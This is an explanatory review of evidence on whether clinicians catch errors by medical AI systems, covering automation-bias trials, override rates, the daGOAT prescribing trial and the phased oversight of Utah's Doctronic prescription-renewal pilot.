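The last questions described a serious reaction to a drug that an AI agent had prescribed. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5. In two of the four versions of the story, the agent acted without telling anyone its confidence, which was either high or low. In the other two, it reported its confidence and escalated the case, and the clinician agreed with it.

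On average, respondents gave the organizations more responsibility than the individuals in all four versions. The gap was least clear when the agent had reported low confidence and the clinician had agreed anyway. When the agent had acted alone, respondents gave the AI company 0.29 points more responsibility if the agent had been confident than if it had been unsure. After an escalation, they gave the clinician 0.16 points less if the agent had been confident. The patient always received the least, even though the survey stated that the patient had consented. In comments at the end of the survey, respondents often worried that clinicians would take the legal blame.

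LaRocco and colleagues conclude that a safe autonomous prescriber needs calibrated thresholds, must handle the two kinds of uncertainty separately, and must record a traceable reason for each decision. They accept that these requirements would remove "much of what 'autonomy' conventionally means." Under the stopping rule, how much autonomy remains seems to depend on the task. Most low-risk refills with complete records might clear the threshold, while most decisions about a new high-risk drug might go to a clinician, in which case the agent would in effect be giving advice.

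The survey's 67.4% result is weaker evidence for calibration than it appears. Respondents read a definition that described halting below a threshold but did not explain calibration, so many may have been endorsing only escalation. Someone who would never let an AI prescribe could also choose the strongest answer, so the figure does not show support for AI prescribing with the mechanism in place. Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and the researchers expect some bias toward negative views.

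It is also a survey of stated preferences. Respondents had no patient waiting and no queue of other cases when they said what they would permit and what they would like to see. The researchers did not test whether clinicians would still accept responsibility for an escalated case if they had less time to review it than they wanted.

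## Do clinicians stop the AI when they should?

A clinician reviewing an AI system's output may accept a wrong output, which lets a harmful action through, or reject a correct one, which deprives the patient of good advice and may delay treatment. Researchers have to measure these errors separately, because a clinician could eliminate the first by rejecting every output, or the second by accepting every output.

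Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, causes many of the cases in which clinicians fail to stop an AI's mistake. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it can also make people miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. When clinicians reject output that is correct, it is often because false alarms have led them to ignore the tool.

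### Both failures in one study

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures in 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that looks up and cites medical sources, and could change their own. The last two rows below, calculated from the published counts, show what two other policies would have achieved.

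| Whose answer counts | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The physician's, before seeing CORA's | 70.8% |
| The physician's, after seeing CORA's | 82.6% |
| CORA's, every time | 87.5% |
| The correct one, whenever either was correct | 94.0% |

CORA helped the physicians, but they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. Although a perfect reviewer would have scored 6.5 percentage points higher than someone who accepted every answer, these physicians lost more than that by rejecting good answers.

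When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, which is when a veto is most valuable, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%).

Both figures depended strongly on whether physicians judged that at least one cited source supported CORA's answer. When they did, they adopted 77% of the right answers that contradicted their own, compared with 34% otherwise. But they resisted only 35% of the wrong ones, compared with 92% otherwise. Citations are supposed to help a reviewer check an answer, but here physicians usually did not resist a wrong answer when they thought a citation supported it.

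The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions. The citations were not randomly assigned, so the questions with convincing citations may have differed in other ways. Some of the physicians' correct first answers were probably guesses, and a physician who guessed would have little reason to stick with the answer.

### What happens when the language model is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

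The group with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Its leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Only half the cases contained errors, so if scores on the other half did not change, the group lost about 28 points on the flawed cases.

The physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT, and about 30% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. They also had more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than a clinician usually spends approving an order. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with bad advice than they would have with none.

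A clinician can also agree with a wrong output without automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples both with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 the pathologist was right without the AI but wrong with it.

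Twelve is still a large share of the errors that these pathologists could have stopped. They reached a correct final diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings. Even if all 26 were correct from the start, the pathologists abandoned 12 of about 38 correct initial diagnoses, nearly a third. The physicians in the CORA study abandoned 17 of 48 (35%). In both studies, clinicians who started with the correct diagnosis usually kept it despite the AI's error, but a veto that fails about a third of the time even then is a weak safeguard on its own.

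Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and reject good suggestions. Some may have done so in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may never have obtained good suggestions, since one proposed explanation was that they lacked skill in writing prompts.

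### Older experiments with medical images

The effect is older than language models. In a well-known experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

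| Radiologist's experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, more experienced radiologists were much more accurate, but even the most experienced followed the suggestion or made some other mistake more than half the time.

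Showing clinicians why the AI reached its answer does not reliably help them catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can increase trust in a wrong recommendation, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

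### Do the results apply to real clinics?

These experiments contained many more errors than a good tool would make. Half the cases in the Pakistani trial were flawed, and 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong, compared with 2.3% in the lung trial. Frequent errors give a reviewer more chances to notice that the tool is unreliable. But a clinician working from a written case cannot examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague.

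*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of PreA, a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. The trial compared the notes of physicians who had PreA's help with those of physicians who didn't. The two sets did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment, and a program trained to tell them apart did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote, but it doesn't show whether they ignored its mistakes or its good ideas.

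The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. A hospital therefore can't apply a rate from any of these experiments to its own staff.

### Why an override rate is hard to interpret

Hospitals have long used medication alerts, which warn doctors when they order a drug that might interact with another or is unsuitable for the patient. These alerts reverse the roles of a clinician stopping an AI, because the clinician proposes the action and the software warns against it. Nanji and colleagues reported in 2014 that clinicians overrode about half of such alerts for outpatients. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate, but the figure was 92% for allergy alerts and only 12% for alerts about dosing in kidney disease.

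The same high override rate can result from good judgment or from habit. Suppose two wards each receive 100 alerts, of which 10 matter, and each ward overrides 90. Doctors on the first ward read every alert and accept the 10 that matter. Doctors on the second dismiss most alerts without reading them, and they override nine of the 10 that matter.

To distinguish them, someone has to judge a sample of overrides and accepted alerts against the patients' records. A low override rate needs the same check. If clinicians agree with an AI system 98% of the time, the system may be very good or the clinicians may have stopped checking. The physician agreement rates that Doctronic reports to Utah have the same weakness.

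### The daGOAT trial

Agreement was also high in one of the few trials in which an algorithm prescribed a drug to real patients, subject to a physician's veto. Chen, Cao and colleagues published the trial in 2025. The patients, in Tianjin, China, had received transplants of blood-forming stem cells. A dangerous complication of these transplants is graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. The drug, ruxolitinib, suppresses the immune system and may prevent the disease, but it can also cause harm, such as low blood cell counts.

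The algorithm, called daGOAT, monitored more than 140 changing measurements and predicted each patient's risk of severe disease. The trial's registry record, Institute of Hematology & Blood Diseases Hospital's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients*, sets the treatment by predicted risk:

- High risk: 5 mg of ruxolitinib twice a day.
- Moderate risk: 2.5 mg twice a day.
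- Low risk: the usual preventive treatment.

Patients were to stay on the drug until at least day 60 after the transplant. If their white blood cell count fell very low, the dose could be halved or the drug stopped.

*Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* (Chen and Gale, 2026) reports that most physicians and patients agreed to let the AI prescribe, although they could modify or decline its recommendations. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also describes compliance as high. Chen and Gale's commentary gives no count of vetoes and no rate of severe disease. The registry lists 115 patients in a single group, all of whom had the algorithm, so any comparison required patients from outside the trial. The trial-listing site Syfrah lists a two-group daGOAT trial that will count cases of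 severe disease within 100 days and also measure survival.

Physicians may have complied so often because daGOAT's prescriptions were good, or because they had no practical way to disagree. Chen and Gale cite an earlier study of breast cancer treatment in which specialists said they needed 15 facts about a patient before recommending a transplant, but an analysis of their recommendations showed that they used three or four. A physician who can weigh a handful of facts cannot recheck a prediction based on 140. The physician can still notice something the algorithm does not take into account, such as a patient who keeps vomiting up the tablets, and a veto in such a system may be most useful for these cases.

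Zhang and colleagues propose a screen for this kind of prescribing. The AI fills in the whole prescription, and the physician can click "Submit" to accept it, edit it before submitting, or click "Void" to veto it. Vetoing takes no more clicks than accepting, which removes one reason to give in. But the physician still starts from a completed prescription rather than a blank form.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 2,708 physicians across China, and 78% expected to be ready to use drug-prescribing AI within five years. But when asked to choose, 66% valued their own autonomy above an AI model's effectiveness. LaRocco and colleagues' American prescribers were far more hostile, but they were asked about AI prescribing without sign-off, so the two groups may agree more than the headline figures suggest. However, hospital managers chose whom to invite to the Chinese survey, and unenthusiastic physicians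 may have been less likely to finish it.

### Time pressure, uneventful monitoring and lost skill

People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot on their minds, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The review attributes both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. A doctor with a full waiting room who trusts a usually reliable tool is focusing on what seems to matter more, which is sensible except when the tool is wrong.

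The time available limits what a review can achieve. A clinician who approves 200 orders an hour has 18 seconds for each, which may be enough to notice a tenfold overdose but is not enough to open the record, find last month's potassium result and consider whether lisinopril is still suitable. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls human review insufficient when clinicians lack time to question outputs or receive too many of them.

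Long periods without errors can also make clinicians less likely to notice an error when one occurs. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began missing more of the jumps within the first half hour. Reviewing an AI system's outputs is more varied than watching a clock, but errors can be much rarer than the jumps were. A clinician who reviews 50 outputs a day will encounter an average of one error a day if 2% are wrong, but only one every 20 working days if 0.1% are wrong.

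Improving the AI may therefore make the reviewer worse, but this need not make patients less safe. Suppose, hypothetically, that clinicians catch half the errors of a system that is wrong 2% of the time. Errors then get through in 1% of outputs. If clinicians catch only a fifth of the errors of a system that is wrong 0.1% of the time, errors get through in 0.08%. A hospital should therefore measure how many errors reach patients as well as how alert the reviewers are. In the second case, little of the safety comes from the veto, which lowers the error rate only from 0.1% to 0.08%.

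A reviewer can also lose the skill needed to recognize an error. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after four Polish centers introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The drop appeared within a few months, but the study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of it.

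*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* argues that checking the AI may itself contribute to this loss. A physician who spends the visit verifying an AI's sources and assessing its confidence has less attention left for reasoning about the patient. The article is a viewpoint and does not measure the effect.

### Who has permission to override?

A clinician who spots an error may have to consult someone else before acting on it. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules at a branch of Shenzhen Traditional Chinese Medicine Hospital, which tested an AI system on a 26-bed ward. Physicians may override any of the system's recommendations. Nurses may reject a suggested task, such as a reminder to measure vital signs, but must consult a physician before overriding a recommendation about diagnosis or treatment.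 The system logs every override.

There are good reasons to require nurses to call a physician before rejecting the AI's recommendation. Nurses may not have the training or the legal authority to choose a different treatment, and the call will prevent some mistaken rejections. But accepting the recommendation requires no call. At 3 a.m., a nurse with a vague worry has to decide whether it justifies waking a doctor, and it is easier to go along with the AI.

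The rule also hinders people who may already be more inclined to defer to the AI. Junior trainees and people without specialist training agree more often with wrong AI outputs, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A hospital could reduce the problem by letting any nurse hold a dose or an order on their own authority, with a physician then deciding whether to cancel, change or release it. This would work for most tablets, which can wait an hour, but not for a drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure up.

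A log of overrides lets the hospital discover that nurses keep rejecting the same bad suggestion. But if it records only overrides, only the people who disagree with the AI have to explain themselves. Logging a sample of acceptances for review would be fairer, and it would also catch bad suggestions that staff accepted. Staff also need to know that they won't be punished for a veto that turns out to be mistaken.

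### Who checks the AI after launch?

Individual vetoes are most useful when someone collects them. If ten doctors each override the same mistake without hearing about the others, the system keeps making it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of clinical AI deployments in 12 studies. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after launch.

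Yesil's short article doesn't identify the review, and its headline overstates the finding. A project may have had a mechanism and not reported it. Doctors may also have kept checking every output without any formal way to report what they found. The sample of 12 studies is also small. If a tenth of all deployments had a mechanism, a random sample of 12 would include none about 28% of the time.

The finding is still plausible because hospitals have little guidance to follow. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, found 39 sources on how to monitor these systems once they are in use. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it contained little about which measures or statistical methods to use.

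*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* recommends that hospitals routinely track override rates, how staff bypass safeguards, and how burdensome clinicians find the checks. A sudden change in the override rate would be informative even though the rate itself is ambiguous. If doctors rejected 5% of an agent's renewals in March and 15% in April, something has probably changed in the agent, the patients or the data, and the hospital should promptly find out what.

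### Where no clinician is at hand

All of this assumes that there is a clinician to review the AI's output. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) considers places in sub-Saharan Africa where there may not be one. The software CAD4TB reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in Tanzania and elsewhere, and can run at remote sites without an internet connection or a trained reader. In an early test in Tanzania, its area under the curve was 0.84, which means that if it were given one person with tuberculosis and one without, it would give the person with tuberculosis the higher score 84% of the time.

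Brown and Yamoah argue that patients in such programs don't learn that software has read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human opinion. They describe a similar gap in Zambia, where AI screens for eye disease caused by diabetes, and in Ghana, where chatbots on mobile phones tell people whether to seek care. For some users the chatbot may be the first and only contact with the health system. They propose that every such system must give patients and clinicians a way to get a human review before the output takes effect, and that health authorities should check for this before buying the system.

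The proposal is reasonable, but a right to review does little good if nobody is available to do the review. Brown and Yamoah present no new data, describe their principles as hypotheses, and list the feasibility of override in understaffed clinics as a question for research. A strict rule could also do harm, because people with tuberculosis may get no X-ray reading at all if their district has no radiologist and cannot use the software without one.

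The errors that matter most, missed diagnoses, are also the hardest to veto because they trigger no action that a clinician could stop. Suppose the software screens 1,000 people and misses two of the 20 who have tuberculosis. A health worker who reviews only the positive results never sees those two, who go home believing they are well and may infect others. Reviewing all 1,000 X-rays would find them but would require the radiologist whom the software replaced.

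Some intermediate arrangements need fewer people. A radiologist in a distant city could read a random sample of the X-rays the software marked negative to estimate how many cases it misses. A health worker with basic training could send anyone with a long-lasting cough for a sputum test, whatever the software reports. This fixed rule can override a negative result but not a positive one, and nobody needs to know how to read an X-ray to apply it.

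### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most encouraging result comes from warning clinicians about the quality of the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 physicians trained in AI diagnose six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians, chosen at random, also saw two cues. The first showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests. The second showed a rating of the recommendation for each case, as a number and a traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

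Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is roughly half the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial, but the comparison is loose because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The design can't show which cue helped. The traffic light is also a monitor made of language models, which tend to make the same mistakes as each other. A green light on a wrong answer might have the same effect as the convincing citations in Chanda and colleagues' study.

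Another remedy is to have clinicians record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether the order matters with 70 US physicians and a customized version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those using only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect the patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first.

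This doesn't settle whether answering first protects against bad advice. The AI alone scored 87%, so the trial mostly measured how well physicians took up good advice, and answering first may make people slower to change their minds whether the advice is good or bad. The CORA study is more informative because every physician in it recorded an answer first, and they still abandoned 35% of the correct answers that CORA contradicted.

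Everett and colleagues also found that physicians' answers influenced the AI. In a sample of cases where the physician answered first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI had seen the physician's answer and apparently leaned toward it, so it might appear to confirm a physician's wrong diagnosis. If a hospital wants two independent opinions, its software should record both before showing either to the other party.

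*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations seem to help only when they make checking the AI's answer easier than working it out alone. A doctor could check a lisinopril renewal in seconds if the AI showed the date and value of the last potassium test. A fluent paragraph justifying the renewal would take longer to read and might only make the decision more persuasive.

### Remedies that still need trials

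Three other ideas seem not to have been tested in comparable clinical trials. The first is to show no recommendation when a case is beyond what the model can handle reliably. Clinicians can't defer to advice they never see. But the system has to detect those cases, and there may be many of them. CORA's search found evidence it classified as sufficient for only 45.5% of one large set of questions. If it showed no recommendation for the rest, physicians would lose its help on more than half the questions. They might also assume that any recommendation it does show is right, which would make its remaining errors harder to stop.

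The second method is to plant test errors among real work, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Suppose a hospital adds four fake orders containing errors to a reviewer's queue each day. After 25 working days the reviewer has seen 100, and if they stopped 80, their true detection rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. An override rate can't provide that figure, because nobody knows how many real errors went unnoticed. Adding some unusual but correct orders would measure how often the reviewer stops orders that should go through.

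Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. But the software must catch every fake order that a reviewer approves before it reaches a pharmacy or a patient. The tests take time away from real orders, and staff may resent them, especially if managers use the scores to punish people.

The third is to limit the workload. A pharmacist who has two hours a day for review and needs four minutes for a careful check can check 30 orders. If the agent sends 120, each gets one minute. The hospital could slow the agent down, add three more pharmacists, or send only the 30 riskiest orders for review and openly let the other 90 go ahead without it. The last option gives up the veto on 90 orders, but with only one minute for each, the pharmacist may not have been able to veto any of them effectively.

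## What have Utah's prescribing pilots shown about review before and after the act?

Utah's contract with Doctronic removes the physician's veto in stages. At first, a physician must check each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Later, physicians check every renewal after it is sent, and eventually they check only a sample. Physicians were still reviewing every order in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot has therefore produced some evidence about review before release and almost none about review afterward.

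### From veto to audit

Utah's AI office and Division of Professional Licensing signed the contract with Doctronic on October 23 and 24, 2025. It covers only prescription renewals, for 192 drugs that treat conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The software confirms the patient's identity, reads the old label and then queries Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the software asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent changes in health and whether the patient has had the appropriate blood tests.

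The contract that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published sets out three phases:

- Phase 1, the first 250 patients. A Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
- Phase 2, the next 1,000 patients. Physicians review every decision retrospectively.
- Phase 3, everyone after that. Physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, analyze the escalated cases every quarter and examine the whole system once a year.

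Physicians lose their veto when phase 2 begins. They still read every case and ask the same questions about it, but only after the prescription has gone out, so they can correct a mistake but not prevent it.

Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals, 10 of them wrong, and physicians recognize two-thirds of the wrong ones they read. The two-thirds figure is roughly how often physicians in the CORA study kept a right answer when the AI contradicted it.

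| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals that a physician reads | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 to 100 |
| Wrong renewals found, on average | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Wrong renewals stopped before the pharmacy has them | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong renewals that no physician finds | 3.3 | 3.3 | 9.3 to 9.7 |

How much the loss of the veto in phase 2 matters depends on how soon a physician reviews the case, and the contract sets no deadline. If the review happens the same evening, the patient may not have collected the tablets, and someone can still cancel the prescription. Even a patient who has collected them has usually been taking the same drug for months, so one more day seldom changes much. A review three weeks later is far less useful, because the patient with high potassium would by then have taken 21 more lisinopril tablets.

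Moving to phase 3 saves physicians much more time but also reduces safety much more, because most wrong renewals then reach patients without a physician ever reading them.

### What a 5% sample can miss

A monthly sample can show that the system as a whole has gone wrong, but it is poor at finding a few individual errors. Take the same 1,000 renewals with 10 wrong, and assume now that the reviewer recognizes every error. With a 5% sample, each wrong renewal has a 95% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is about

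0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

With a 10% sample, the chance of finding no errors is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If reviewers recognize only two-thirds of the errors in the cases they review, that chance rises to 50%, and to 71% with the smaller sample.

A month in which reviewers find no errors is therefore weak evidence that the error rate is low. If a physician reads 50 renewals and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. If reviewers check a random 5% of renewals and there are 10 errors a month, there is roughly a one in five chance that they will find none for three months in a row, even if they catch every error in the renewals they read.

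Sampling works much better when errors are common. If a faulty update made 100 of the 1,000 renewals wrong, a 5% sample would have less than a 1% chance of missing all of them. The state could then end the pilot or return it to phase 1. But the sample would have identified only about five of the 100 affected patients, and someone would have to review the other 950 renewals to find the rest.

Doctronic could get more from the same number of reviews by choosing them according to risk. For example, physicians could read every blood thinner renewal and very few allergy tablet renewals.

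### Who else can stop a renewal

Once physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance, the contract relies on four other safeguards:

- The patient can ask for a physician at any point in the process, and can complain to the state's AI office.
- The pharmacist can escalate any renewal to a Doctronic physician, using a direct line that the company must provide.
- Automatic triggers send a case to a physician when it is too complex, when information conflicts or when the patient may have a complication from the drug.
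- A second AI system, a language model acting as a judge, reviews all patient interactions.

The first two are real vetoes because they put a person between the software and the tablets. But patients and pharmacists are unlikely to notice a problem that shows up only in a blood test. The automatic triggers also stop a renewal before release, if the software has the information that should set them off. The contract describes the judge's job as quality assurance and safety monitoring, but doesn't clearly give it the power to hold a renewal. The judge is also part of Doctronic's own monitoring platform.

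In phase 2, Doctronic must track how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. These figures will be as hard to interpret as an override rate, because a pharmacist who escalates nothing may just be busy.

The state has the broader power to end the contract at any time. If the company fails to meet an obligation, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem and void the contract if the plan is inadequate.

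### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as complications or a need for new blood tests. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information first for the other 9%.

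A second physician then looked at the cases in which the first had asked for more. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Applied to 100 requests, the published rates give:

| What the software did | What the physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended a renewal | The first physician agreed | 65.5 |
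| Recommended a renewal | The first wanted more information, the second did not | 4.3 |
| Recommended a renewal | Neither found it appropriate | 2.2 |
| Escalated the case | The physician agreed | 19.3 |
| Escalated the case | The physician thought it overly cautious | 8.7 |

For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 6 or 7 renewals that a physician did not accept unchanged. In phase 1, the physician could hold these. If the same rates applied to 1,000 requests in phase 2, about 65 such renewals would go to pharmacies before a physician questioned them.

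Perhaps few of the 65 would do any harm. A physician's request for a blood test doesn't show that the renewal was wrong, and the result may well be normal. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic, using a published scale of medical risk, had rated all the disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

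That record is reassuring about the pilot but is weaker evidence about the software, because a physician had approved every renewal that reached a pharmacy. A dangerous recommendation that the physician stopped would not have caused an incident. The disagreements are better evidence of how the software would perform alone, but Doctronic rated those itself.

The 91% figure is a fairer measure than the 97%. Only the cases that the first physician questioned went to a second, so the extra review could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. If second physicians had also read the approved renewals and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the software in only about 86% of cases.

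Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, although the state has begun an independent review. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If that information left out a high potassium result, the physician might not know about it and would then agree with the software.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither its article nor TechTarget's gives the number of cases. If the software had recommended 100 renewals, an agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%. With 1,000 renewals, the range would be about 89% to 93%.

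Outside testers who tried to misuse the software found potential vulnerabilities. The state's AI office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories.

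The interests of the company and the patient may diverge over the overly cautious escalations. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state, by contrast, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Less caution would spare some patients a wait. But once Doctronic changes the software, the phase 1 results apply to an earlier version, and the agreement rate has to be measured again before anyone relies on it. Michelle Mello of Stanford similarly warned in *JAMA Health Forum* that vendors may change a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it first received.

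### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the state's medical board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped benefiting from the current one. A patient whose refills continue without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

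The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician was reviewing every renewal before release, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The state also reminded the board that its role is advisory.

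This was a good reason not to suspend phase 1, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to phases 2 and 3, in which nobody makes a fresh clinical decision before the renewal goes out. The case for the whole contract has the same problem. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary, counts the review of the first 250 patients among the pilot's "meaningful safeguards", but that review is temporary.

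The benchmarks were also a weak point. The original contract lists what Doctronic must measure, such as the rate of agreement between physicians and the software, but sets no passing score. With one prescription each, 250 patients would provide only about 1.3 prescriptions per drug, so some drugs could have reached phase 2 without a physician ever checking a renewal.

In a June letter to the board about the later phases, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the software is safe to use independently. It said an evaluation should also check whether the software misses important problems, causes medication errors or works less well for some groups of patients. The College urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe and effective, with appropriate physician oversight.

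The College is right to question agreement rates, since a physician and the software can make the same mistake. But some of the evidence it wants can come only from the later phases. Phase 1 can't show whether pharmacists catch bad renewals that no physician has seen. A cautious compromise would be to start phase 2 with the lowest-risk drugs and require same-day review.

### Should the software see the patient's record?

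Doctronic's physicians can veto a bad renewal only if the information they see suggests a problem. In a May 6, 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's health record. A pharmacy network's data show which drugs the patient has collected, while the health record may also show blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and a doctor's decision to stop the drug.

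The office compared three options. The strictest would let Doctronic renew a prescription only after it retrieved the record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment with one of its clinicians. The second would require Doctronic to recommend one of these steps and to document the reason if the patient declined both. The third would leave the pilot unchanged.

The office chose the second, arguing that ordinary renewals often involve no better information. Doctors approve refill requests in batches with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of a drug the patient is taking without the prescriber's approval. A strict rule would also make access harder for people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

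The comparison with ordinary care is fair, but it supports the pilot less than it seems to. The office acknowledges that a patient's history matters most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for. The strict option would also have let in people without a regular doctor through the free appointment. It would have excluded only those who could not or would not take either route.

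The memorandum gives two further reasons why the strict rule would add little safety. The first, that physicians were reviewing every renewal, again holds only in phase 1. The second is that the drug list already leaves out drugs that need routine blood tests. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes lisinopril and spironolactone, both of which can raise potassium. The memorandum itself proposes a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, which is also on the list.

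Its proposals for particular drugs are more protective:

- For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the software must ask about bleeding, recent or planned procedures and certain other drugs before every refill. Any "yes" sends the case to a physician. Recent blood results must be on file, and the patient must see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year.
- For steroids such as prednisone, the software may not renew short courses. Long-term users must see a physician at day 60 and every quarter after that.
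- For chlorthalidone, a blood test must be on file within 30 days of the first refill, and the patient must see a physician at day 90.

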